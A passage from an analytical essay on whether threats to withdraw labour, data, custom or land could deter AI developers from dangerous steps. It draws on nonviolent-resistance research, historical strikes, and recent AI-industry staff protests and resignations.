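The actor may also doubt that people would carry out the threat after the act. If the company can take the product off the market, a walkout after the launch could still pressure it to do so. But if it has published a dangerous model's weights, nobody can recall them, and engineers who walked out would lose their pay without preventing anything. An employer who expects them to reason this way will set p low. A strike ballot or a public pledge can raise p, because it makes backing down embarrassing.

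### Power as cooperation

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued around 1550, in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, that rulers depend on the people who obey them. He wondered why so many people put up with one tyrant who has no power except what they give him. He argued that they did not need to fight the tyrant. If they stopped serving him, he would fall like a statue that had lost its base.

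The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent action on this idea in the 1970s. Martin (1989) gives a sympathetic but critical account of it in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*. Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects. A ruler's power comes from authority, people, skills and knowledge, material resources, the ability to punish, and intangible factors such as habits of obedience. All of these depend on cooperation. For example, a ruler needs obedient police officers to punish disobedience. People obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, or because they lack the confidence to refuse. Sharp concludes that a ruler's power collapses if enough people actively withdraw their consent, but that grumbling does not threaten it.

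Martin objects that this leaves out the structures that make people hard to organise and easy to replace. A factory's employees could in principle leave and start producing on their own, but they would need premises and equipment that belong to someone else, and the company could usually replace them easily. Employees may also be divided by status, pay, sex or ethnicity, and many benefit from the system that exploits them. In a bureaucracy nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates, so it is hard to say who the ruler is. McGuinness (1993), in *Gene Sharp's theory of power*, developed a feminist critique of Sharp's notion of consent. Martin likewise doubts that women could end male domination simply by withdrawing consent, because upbringing, law, violence and the division of labour all sustain it.

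The central claim still holds despite these objections, since a ruler whom nobody obeyed would have no power. But the objections show that a usable threat requires much more. In terms of the condition above, a supply of recruits shortens m, and divisions among the workers lower p. Martin adds that technology affects how long people can resist, because a community that can feed and shelter itself can hold out longer. He still considers Sharp's theory far more useful to activists than the structural theories he compares it with, which explain why power persists but offer less guidance on what to do about it.

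### The record of nonviolent campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), the best-known test of Sharp's ideas, compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all tried to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. Stephan and Chenoweth classed each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and counted it as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that standard, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones.

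Stephan and Chenoweth credit this mainly to wider participation and to the way violence against unarmed people can turn a ruler's own supporters against him. Among campaigns that faced violent repression, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully. Large-scale disobedience within the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. Contrary to the theory, the data did not show that nonviolent methods made such disobedience significantly more likely. The data also did not cover disobedience among civil servants.

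These results suggest that who withdraws cooperation matters as much as how many people do. A government funded by oil from wells that foreign crews run needs little from the villagers it drives off their land. To put pressure on it, the villagers would have to win over people it does need. Stephan and Chenoweth mention the peace researcher Johan Galtung's related point that a movement may have less leverage over an opponent whose language, religion or culture differs from its own.

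Success has since become rarer. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 and tightened the time limit, requiring campaigns to succeed within a year of their peak.

| Campaigns | Nonviolent successes | Violent successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves, though governments may also have learned to divide them and provoke them into violence. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Social media made it easier to gather a crowd quickly than to build an organisation that could plan and negotiate. More than half of the recent nonviolent movements also had a violent fringe. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*,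 Chenoweth and Schock (2015) found no benefit from armed struggle alongside nonviolent campaigns, and some evidence of indirect harm.

The explanation most relevant to withdrawal is that movements came to rely on demonstrations and neglected strikes, which disrupt an economy more. Chenoweth's example of a strike with leverage is the one Hong Kong hospital workers held in February 2020 to make the government close the border with mainland China and keep the coronavirus out. The government closed all but three crossings. Chenoweth credits the strike. The city's leader denied that it had influenced her, but a government that wants to discourage further strikes has a reason to deny that one worked.

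The main objection to the data is that failed nonviolent campaigns may be missing. A failed armed revolt leaves bodies and newspaper reports, whereas police can break up a small peaceful movement before anyone abroad hears of it. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reran the eight statistical models from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, which used the same set of campaigns. In three, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced a difference that large. He then took the most detailed model that still showed a significant advantage and added invented failures modelled on real ones. On average, adding one was enough to make the advantage no longer significant.

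This is less damaging than it sounds. The model covered only 134 of the 323 campaigns and controlled for the number of participants, even though attracting more participants is one of the ways nonviolence is supposed to help. When Dworschak removed that control, it took more missing failures to erase the advantage, though other factors left out of the model could still have distorted the result. The raw gap is also harder to erase. The data contain 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns, so a 53% success rate means about 56 successes. To bring that rate down to the 26% for violent campaigns, the researchers would need to have missed about 110 failures, more than all the nonviolent campaigns they found. Dworschak claims only that the book's statistics do not firmly establish that civil resistance works better than violence, not that civil resistance fails.

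Alexei Anisin, in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), added 19th-century campaigns and others missing from the original data, and put the success rate of nonviolent campaigns at 48%. He also found that campaigns involving riots or violent self-defence did better than strictly peaceful ones. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, reply that his categories are questionable. For example, he classed a campaign in Madagascar as violent although protesters threw rocks in only 2% of its 147 recorded events. Large movements are also more likely both to win and to include some rioters, so the riots may not have helped.

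Onken and colleagues raise a more basic problem with the original comparison, which is that nonviolent campaigns may succeed more often because they were more popular to begin with. Movements that can attract huge numbers may choose nonviolence because it suits them, while those with few supporters take up arms. If so, an unpopular group that gave up its weapons would not double its chances.

Even perfect data on these campaigns would provide little direct evidence about deterrence. The campaigns combine marches with strikes, and most tried to remove a government, which is a much larger demand than asking it to refrain from one act. If fear of a strike stopped a ruler from acting, there may have been no campaign to count. The 53% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a threat to withdraw would work against a company or a government, though it is better evidence that rulers with armies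 can depend on unarmed people.

### The strike against the Kapp Putsch

On Saturday, 13 March 1920, several thousand soldiers marched into Berlin to overthrow Germany's elected government. Their leaders were General Walther von Lüttwitz and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official who declared himself chancellor. The head of the army office refused to send other troops against them, and most of the ministers fled. Trade unions and the governing Social Democrats called a general strike. By Monday it had stopped trains and trams and cut off much of Berlin's gas, water and electricity. As many as 12 million people took part across the country. Kapp gave up on Wednesday, four days after taking power.

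The strike did not deter Kapp, because the unions called it after he had acted. But it shows how quickly a withdrawal can cause a decisive loss. Kapp had no time to look for replacements and could not have replaced 12 million strikers anyway.

Officials had started refusing to cooperate before the strike took hold. On the first day, senior civil servants declined to take Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not pay him without an authorised signature. He had enough soldiers to take the money by force, but by one account their commander said his officers were not bank robbers. Kapp could not use the state without its officials, and the strike left Berlin without transport and power. On the last day the Berlin security police, who had gone along with the coup, demanded that he resign.

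The officials' refusal and the strike made each other more effective, so the credit can't be reliably divided between them. A bank clerk can refuse more safely when the whole city is on strike, and strikers have more reason to hold out if the new government can't pay its soldiers. Per person, the officials certainly mattered more, since a few hundred of them blocked what Kapp most needed in his first two days, but they probably couldn't have kept it up alone. When civil servants and bank staff in Petrograd refused to work for the Bolsheviks in late 1917, the new government took money from the state bank under armed guard, and the refusal collapsed within months.

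Workers have also failed when they went on strike without the support of officials. In May 1926 about 1.7 million British workers struck in support of coal miners whose employers wanted to cut their pay. The civil service, police and army stayed loyal to the government, which had spent months preparing, and volunteers drove buses and trains. The union leaders called off the strike after nine days without winning any concessions. This suggests that the German strike against Kapp would have been less effective if the ministries had worked for him. But two cases cannot prove that a withdrawal needs both workers and officials, and Britain's elected government had far more public support than Kapp did.

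Later events show how much this threat depends on strikers being hard to replace. In July 1932 the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed the elected government of Prussia, the country's largest state. Social Democratic and union leaders considered another general strike but decided against it. More than five million people were unemployed, and the leaders feared that strikers would lose their jobs to people desperate for work. The success of the 1920 strike had not deterred Papen, who also had the army on his side.

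### The controllers the government replaced

On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay, a 32-hour week and better working conditions. New controllers needed years of training, so the strikers looked almost impossible to replace. But the law barred federal employees from striking. President Ronald Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return, then dismissed the more than 11,000 who stayed out. The government withdrew recognition from their union that autumn.

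The government needed only enough controllers to keep an acceptable number of planes in the air, not 13,000 new ones. The Federal Aviation Administration, their employer, had begun planning for a strike well in advance. It cut the flight schedule and spaced planes further apart. About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 from the armed forces were soon handling roughly 80% of normal traffic. They worked long hours, and staffing took about ten years to recover. As the union had expected, m was very long, but the government had made v small enough to bear.

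Other people's choices contributed to this. Pilots kept flying, although they could have grounded the system by declaring it unsafe, and most passengers accepted fewer flights. The controllers were mainly demanding better pay and hours for themselves, so other workers had little reason to risk their jobs for them. Holding out was also worth far more to Reagan than the cost of the pay rise, because other federal unions might have tried the same if he had given in to an illegal strike.

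The union was also trying to force the government to do something new. The economist Thomas Schelling called this *compellence* and argued that it is usually harder than deterrence. Someone who gives way to a deterrent threat can do nothing and claim they never meant to act. Reagan could not have granted the pay rise without visibly backing down. The controllers' defeat is therefore stronger evidence about replaceability than about whether employees could stop an employer from taking a dangerous step that many people opposed.

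### What a threat to withdraw needs

The cases add two quantities to the condition. Let h be the number of months that the people who withdraw can hold out, and let p₀ be the actor's estimate of the chance that they would withdraw even if it gave up the act. The threat then deters if

(p − p₀) × v × min(m, h) > G

where min(m, h) is the smaller of the two times. From this come five requirements: the actor must depend on the people who threaten to withdraw, enough of them must take part, and they must be able to hold out. They also need a clear demand and a believable promise to resume work if the actor meets it.

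Each of them is harder to meet because people lose something by withdrawing, while those who keep working share in any success. Economists call the second problem *free riding*. Suppose that 1,000 engineers would each give $50,000 to stop the unsafe product, and that a month's strike costs each of them $10,000 in pay. If all of them strike and win, each is $40,000 better off. But if one engineer's joining raises the chance of winning by only one percentage point, she gains $500 on average and loses $10,000, so she does better to keep working while the others strike. In the threshold model described earlier, people join once enough others have, but a free rider may stay at work because the strike looks likely to succeed without her.

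*Dependence* determines v. The ideal group is small and hard to replace, which also reduces free riding. If the company needs just five specialists, each may raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points or more, which would make joining worth at least $10,000 to her. But the company could buy off all five for $1 million each and still keep $55 million of its gain. Free riders also reduce the employer's losses from a strike, because they can cover some of the strikers' work.

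The *number* of people who refuse affects both v and p. An employer that sees half the staff wavering will expect a smaller walkout, or none. Unions have traditionally dealt with free riding through membership dues, benefits reserved for members and social pressure on people who cross picket lines. Those methods take years to build, so people who start organising only when a dangerous act is imminent will mostly have to rely on conviction.

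*Endurance* matters even when nobody can be replaced. In the first version of the example, the company needed six months to find new engineers. If the engineers can afford only two months without pay, they can cost the company only $40 million, less than the $60 million gain, so the company can wait for them to return. A strike fund that paid 1,000 people half of a $10,000 monthly salary for six months would need $30 million, or $30,000 from each of them in advance. People can also free ride on the fund by leaving others to pay into it.

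A *clear demand* specifies which act the actor must avoid. If engineers demand "Do not sell this product until an outside laboratory has approved it," the company can comply and others can check that it has. If they demand only that it take safety seriously, the company can't know whether any concession would satisfy them. But people who risk their pay want something for it, and the easiest way to recruit more of them is to add their grievances to the list of demands. Each addition makes a walkout more likely, but it also means the company must concede more, so the threatened loss has to be larger to deter it.

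The *promise to resume* keeps p₀ low. Suppose the company thinks a walkout is 70% likely if it sells the product and 30% likely if it doesn't. Selling raises the chance by only 40 percentage points, so the expected extra loss is $48 million, and the company will go ahead. It would have held back if it had been sure that not selling would keep the engineers at work.

Leaders can find this promise hard to keep, because people who have endured hardship in a strike may not want to stop when the original demand is met. In 1920 the German unions continued their strike for several days after Kapp gave up because they wanted a say in the next government and the removal of ministers they blamed for the coup. They got promises, few of which the government kept. In the Ruhr, the coal and steel region, tens of thousands of workers had taken up arms, and many would not put them down. The army killed more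 than 1,000 of the workers within weeks.

The actor may also break its promise. An employer may drop a plan until everyone is back at work, then revive it when the strikers have spent their savings and don't want to walk out again. Strikers are safer if the agreement lets outsiders check what the employer does, and if they stay organised and keep enough money for a second strike.

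## Withdrawal by the people who build, supply and use AI

An AI developer depends on its researchers and engineers, on the people who make its chips and maintain its data centres, on towns that will accept those data centres, and on users who pay for its products and produce data. Any of these groups could refuse to cooperate. Timing matters as well as the requirements above, because a refusal that takes two years to affect a company does nothing about the model it is training now. The table ranks the groups by roughly how soon their refusal would affect a frontier developer.

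| Group | When the developer would feel it | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Office security guards | The same day | Staff can work from home |
| Researchers and engineers | Days | Colleagues and AI agents can take over some of the work |
| Paying users | Weeks | New customers replace them |
| Data-centre technicians | Weeks | Software works around broken machines |
| Chip makers | Months | Chips already installed keep running |
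| People who supply data | Months, at the next training run | The company keeps what it has already collected |
| Towns near planned data centres | Years | Other towns may accept |

A refusal to work that disrupts a company immediately may still give people little leverage. In August 2026 Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days because a contractor had warned that its security guards might strike (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home*). The guards' union said it knew nothing about a strike. The following week, about 14,000 guards at the Californian offices of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies authorised one (The News International, 2026, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*). A strike by guards can empty an office within hours, but researchers can keep working from home, so v is small. Also, the guards'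 dispute was with the staffing agencies that employ them, which could settle it without any AI company changing what it builds.

### How OpenAI's staff overruled its board

Researchers have far more leverage, and OpenAI's staff used it in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, the company's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. By Monday, most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, and more than 700 eventually signed. Late on Tuesday, the company announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

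The employees' threat to quit met every requirement. OpenAI could not have replaced 90% of its staff quickly enough, and the directors had good reason to believe the threat because employees had signed their names to it. The employees had jobs waiting at Microsoft, so they could hold out indefinitely. Their demand was clear, and nobody doubted that they would go back to work under Altman. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, might have collapsed without him.

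But the staff used this power against a board that was trying to restrain its chief executive, though it is less clear that the board also meant to restrain AI. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety or the pace of development. Still, OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit board in charge so that it could overrule commercial interests, and the staff showed that the board could not do this without their consent.

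People who want AI to slow down would find it hard to repeat the success of OpenAI's employees in November 2023. Those employees were threatening to carry on the same work at Microsoft, so the board could not have stopped that work by holding out. Engineers striking over safety would defeat their own purpose by accepting a rival's offer to build the same thing, so they would have to live on savings, probably with their chief executive against them. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a frontier company depends on its researchers, but it does little to show that they would refuse to build something dangerous.

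### Google's military contracts

Google employees did once refuse work on moral grounds and win. In 2018 the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons. The contract was worth about $9 million, although internal emails show that some at Google expected it to bring in much more later. G was therefore small compared with the cost of losing engineers whom competitors were eager to hire.

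The employees got Google out of Maven, but other contractors took over and the project continued. By 2026 Maven was using Anthropic's AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. Anthropic refused to allow its models in autonomous "kill chains", in which a system finds and attacks a target without human involvement. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and eventually agreed to one with OpenAI that allowed this use, the newsletter reports. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter urging their companies to resist such demands, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Google, which had dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025, announced a classified Pentagon contract in April 2026.

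At Google DeepMind in London, opponents of this work have tried to build an organisation that could strike. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 staff there wanted to join the Communication Workers Union. One of the organisers was Sofia Liguori, who used AI to route electricity more efficiently. According to HR News, she helped arrange a demonstration in February 2026, and used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract. She resigned in October and said afterwards that the staff should have gone on strike that year.

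Liguori had little leverage alone, because Google's military work did not depend on her research into power grids. A larger group would have more, but its members would first have to agree. Nearly everyone at OpenAI wanted the same thing in November 2023, whereas Liguori told reporters that many of her colleagues accept the argument that the West must defend itself against Russia and China. Google has also been willing to fire protesters. In April 2024 it dismissed about 28 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The protesters' group puts the total at about 50. Google said they had disrupted its offices and made colleagues feel unsafe, while some of those fired said that many of the group had not entered the offices. They complained to the US labour board, but no outcome was public by late October 2026.

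### Letters and resignations in 2026

The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, had much more powerful supporters, including Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government for help with tools to slow AI down, but did not say they would stop working if the government did nothing. The economist Albert Hirschman called this kind of complaint *voice*, as opposed to *exit*, or leaving.

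Objections from the people who do the work are effective partly because those people can leave. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that AI companies respond to objections because they fear their staff will decide the company is in the wrong, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it. In the deterrence condition, a letter can raise p if managers suspect that some signatories might leave. *Pacing the Frontier* probably did little to raise p, because a chief executive who was willing to sign the letter himself learns nothing from it about who would quit.

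Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake, while Fortune quoted him as saying that Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Anthropic could easily do without one researcher, so any effect had to come through publicity. Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the pollster David Shor found the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week that month as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues.

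Others left in the following weeks. Robert O'Callahan quit a Google DeepMind team that was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over the company's safety culture, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. O'Callahan's departure slightly slowed a project he considered harmful, but when Robinson left, OpenAI lost someone whose job was to tell the public about its models' faults.

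### Whether cautious employees should quit

The case for quitting is that people who think their work might help kill everyone should stop doing it and warn others. Posts such as *Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit* had already made this appeal when the blogger Scott Alexander answered it on LessWrong in autumn 2026 in *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to the definition quoted in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, worried employees should quit, worried companies should stop, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever their rivals do.

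Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen. He therefore wants to protect a fallback, Plan C, in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can and use the extra time to make it safer. They release it at the last moment before less careful rivals overtake them. This plan depends on careful employees staying to do the safety work and on careful companies continuing to build so that they keep their lead.

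Much of the disagreement comes down to how well Plan C would work. Let a be the chance of a global pause, S₁ the chance that things go well if there is one, and S₂ the chance that they go well if there is not. The overall chance of a good outcome is

a × S₁ + (1 − a) × S₂

Alexander has put the overall chance of disaster at 25%. If a is 10% and S₁ is 95%, both invented figures, his estimate implies that S₂ is about 73%. A wave of resignations would then improve the odds only if it raised the chance of a pause by more than four percentage points for every point it took off S₂. If S₂ were only 10%, the resignations would improve the odds if they raised the chance of a pause by just over one point for every point lost. Two people who agree about the effects of resignations could therefore disagree about whether to resign because their estimates of S₂ differ.

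Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that it makes sense to prepare for both plans. But he expects reasonable resignations to help bring about a pause, and thinks they might even help Plan C, in which case there would be no trade-off. He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. He argues that in practice it is the same as an openly nationalist plan to win the race, since the people behind both think they are the good guys and must get there first.

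In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks Alexander picked a weak version of stopping. He says a company could stop training frontier models, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if nobody followed. It would lose some of its lead but keep its people. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. In early December, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quoted a reply in which Alexander ranked a pause that everyone joins first and a pause among the most careful companies second. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to do if attempts at both fail.

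One objection to any unilateral stop is that other developers would continue. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back gives its rivals time to win over its customers, investors and researchers. Under its safety framework, OpenAI might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. If the leading company is three months ahead and its whole staff quits, the frontier falls back by only three months. A walkout has more effect if it persuades other companies or a government to act, which was the aim of Coxon's public letter.

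Resignations also remove the people most cautious about AI first. In Granovetter's example, 100 people will each join a protest once a certain number of others have joined. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, so the protest grows until everyone has joined. If the ten people with the lowest thresholds resign beforehand, the remaining 90 all wait for at least ten others, and nobody starts. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. A former researcher said in 2024 that the company's AGI safety staff had shrunk from about 30 people to 16. Within a year of Altman's return, the company had grown from 770 employees to 1,700, so their share of the workforce fell from about 4% to 1%.

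Cautious employees could avoid this by staying and refusing only the work they consider dangerous. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* guesses that a company would usually sideline such a person rather than make them a martyr. The employee would then have less influence and some awkward relations with colleagues, but would still be there to join a strike. The contributor also thinks Coxon's departure was valuable partly because it led colleagues who stayed to say what they thought.

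### Linked strikes

Alexander has since backed collective pressure from employees who stay. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he describes the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which supports employees who want to organise. They would not need a recognised union, because the US National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activity", which can mean as few as two employees acting together over their working conditions. A company may not fire people for joining such a group, planning demands with colleagues or striking over those conditions, although it may hire permanent replacements during a strike.

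Many safety demands are also about working conditions. Alexander's examples include protection for whistleblowers, outside audits and the size of safety teams. He thinks automated research would be a popular first issue because it threatens researchers' jobs, so even colleagues who do not fear a catastrophe might join. Strikers would lose their legal protection if the strike had nothing to do with the workplace. Alexander thinks this would matter less to AI researchers than to most workers, because the best are worth tens of millions of dollars each and a company would hesitate to fire dozens of them at once.

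His boldest idea is to link strikes at different companies. Suppose OpenAI told its staff to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because otherwise Anthropic would build one first. The OpenAI group could ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike if Anthropic tried to build such a model. If the answer was yes, OpenAI would have less to fear from holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company gets 5 for racing alone and 4 if both companies slow down. If a strike would cut the payoff for racing alone by 3, a company does better to slow down with its rival as long as it thinks a strike is more than one-third likely. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which each company does best to slow down if it trusts the other to do the same.

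Such groups could also help with verification. Inspectors can count chips and data centres but learn very little about research on better methods, and employees see that research every day. Alexander suggests that an independent staff organisation could make executives' promises more believable by threatening to protest if the executives broke one. He adds that agreements between groups of workers attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies.

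The proposal has several weak points. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model, and that his own example may be only borderline legal, especially if it looked like a secret deal between the chief executives. He welcomes borderline cases anyway, because he thinks a lawsuit might last longer than it takes to build AGI. The American law does not protect supervisors, which could exclude researchers who manage teams. It also does not apply to DeepMind's staff in London, and British law does not protect strikes in support of another company's workers. Staff at different companies would also have to tell each other what their employers were building. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, few of their former colleagues will want to test what is allowed.

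It is also uncertain how many people would join a strike. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, divides the builders of advanced AI into those who would rather be doing anything else but believe things would go worse without them, and those who would rather do nothing else. A strike over safety could attract the first group, although their belief is also a reason to keep working. The second group would be more likely to take over the strikers' work.

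### How much research Claude already leads

Alexander tells AI employees to act soon because self-improving AI could start making them obsolete as early as 2027, and they may never have so much leverage again. The most direct evidence that AI could replace them comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

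In the earlier example, a six-month walkout cost a company $120 million, and the threat worked if the company thought a walkout was more than 50% likely. If AI could do 26% of the strikers' work, the loss would fall to about $89 million, and the threat would work only if the company thought a walkout was more than 68% likely. Once AI could do half the work, even a certain walkout would not deter the company. AI's share of the work rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months, so it is plausible that some research teams could reach half in 2027.

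But the index does not measure how much work would continue during a strike. Claude leads this research under human supervision, so some of the 26% might stop if the supervisors walked out too. People still lead the remaining 74%, which fits what METR heard in its interviews at the company. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and they may misjudge who led a project when people and AI worked closely together. Only two data points have been published, so nobody can tell whether the share will rise quickly towards 100% or slow because the easiest work has already been handed over. The figures therefore support Alexander's advice to organise early better than they support his date.

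### Technicians, chip makers and towns

A company can run a data centre without technicians for a while, but it is hard to do so in the long run because somebody has to replace broken parts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, 419 unexpected failures interrupted the work in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled the rest. If the technicians went on strike, broken machines would pile up and the company would notice within weeks, but it could move its most important training run to the machines that still worked.

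Chip makers have an even stronger position in theory, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Stopping its factories would affect every frontier developer at once, which no walkout at a single AI company could do. But the chips already in use would keep running. If the computing power available for AI grows 2.5-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, losing one month's production would leave developers with about 7% less computing power than they would have had. This would set them back by a month, starting when the missing chips were due.

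Chip workers would also have to stop production, which is difficult. In July 2024 thousands of workers at Samsung Electronics, a leading maker of memory chips, began the first strike in the company's history, seeking better pay and leave. Samsung's factories are highly automated, and the company said the strike did not disrupt production. The workers went back about four weeks later without a deal. Nobody has yet organised a large strike by chip workers over how AI developers use the chips.

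Towns can withhold land, water and planning permission. Data Center Watch, a research project, found that local opposition in the United States blocked $18 billion worth of data-centre projects and delayed another $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025. Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes the campaigns against giant data centres as an earlier stage of the same backlash that is now leading tech workers to join unions.

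Residents can hold out longer than strikers because they lose no pay by refusing a data centre. But developers can often go elsewhere, and sometimes they can still build on the same site. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and went ahead with a new design that did not need the city's water. Refusals would have to spread across whole regions before they limited how much computing power a company could build, and even then the shortage would begin only when the blocked data centres had been due to open.

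Most towns also have no way to use the threat of refusing a data centre to improve AI safety. Residents who object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills will object just as much whether or not the models trained there are carefully tested. In the deterrence condition, p₀ then equals p, so the developer has a reason to build somewhere else but not to change its models. A town could give it a reason to change them by granting permission only to companies that accepted outside safety inspections, but a neighbouring town might want the tax revenue and not impose that condition.

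### Customers and their data

Customers can leave a company in minutes. After OpenAI reached its deal with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day, according to the research firm Sensor Tower, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Within days OpenAI added limits on domestic surveillance to the contract. The boycott may have contributed, but OpenAI's employees were objecting at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the boycott mattered.

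Fast growth protects a company from all but the largest boycotts. If its revenue is tripling every year, a company recovers from a sudden 5% loss in 17 days and from a 20% loss in about ten weeks. Boycotters also tend to move to a competitor. That can reward a more careful company, as it did Anthropic, but the money still pays for frontier AI. To slow the whole industry, people would have to stop paying for AI altogether, and many of them now need it at work.

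In a *data strike*, people withhold or delete the information that companies use to train their systems. Nicholas Vincent and Brent Hecht simulated a related tactic, in which some of a company's users give their data to a small competitor, in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* (2021). In some cases, data from 20% of the users was enough for the competitor to reach 80% of the original company's best performance. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to help a rival, but it also implies that a company might perform almost as well as before even if a strike left it with only a fifth of its users' data.

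Language models show the same pattern. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that when data is the limiting factor, a model's error in predicting text is proportional to D^−0.095, where D is the amount of training data. Losing a share s of typical data therefore multiplies the error by (1 − s)^−0.095.

| Share of the data withdrawn | Rise in prediction error |
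|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 24% |

A data strike could not quickly withhold a large share of training data, because companies already have copies of most of what people have written. If every user stopped writing for a year, a developer that had already collected ten years of posts would have ten years of data instead of eleven, and its model's error would be less than 1% higher than otherwise. People may also be unable to remove what they have already posted. In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, agreed to supply OpenAI with data. Some users deleted or defaced their answers in protest, and the site restored the answers and suspended the users.

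The formula assumes that the missing data is much like the rest. A few hundred specialists who write and check difficult problems in medicine or mathematics might do more damage by stopping than millions of people who post holiday photographs, because nobody else has produced the same material. But AI companies pay for this work, often through several contractors, so specialists who refuse it lose income. The companies can also raise their offers until somebody accepts.

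## What is left of the threat when machines can do the work

A company can offer more money when specialists refuse to write training data, and it can move work off broken machines when the technicians who repair them strike. It could do neither if nearly everyone stopped working at once. The damage from such a stoppage would depend on how much of the work machines could do without people.

### The cost if everyone stopped

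Economists often describe an economy with a formula that gives its output from its capital (buildings and equipment) and its labour. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one can stand in for the other. If it is below one, output stops when either of them runs out. With capital K, labour L, equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, output is

Y = 2KL / (K + L)

Suppose capital is fixed at 1 and labour starts at 1, so output is also 1. Labour here includes machines that do the same jobs as people. If people supply a share s of the labour and they all stop working, labour falls to 1 − s and output falls by s / (2 − s).

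| Share of labour that people supply | Fall in output if they all stop |
|---|---|
| All | 100% |
| Half | 33% |
| A tenth | 5% |
| A hundredth | 0.5% |

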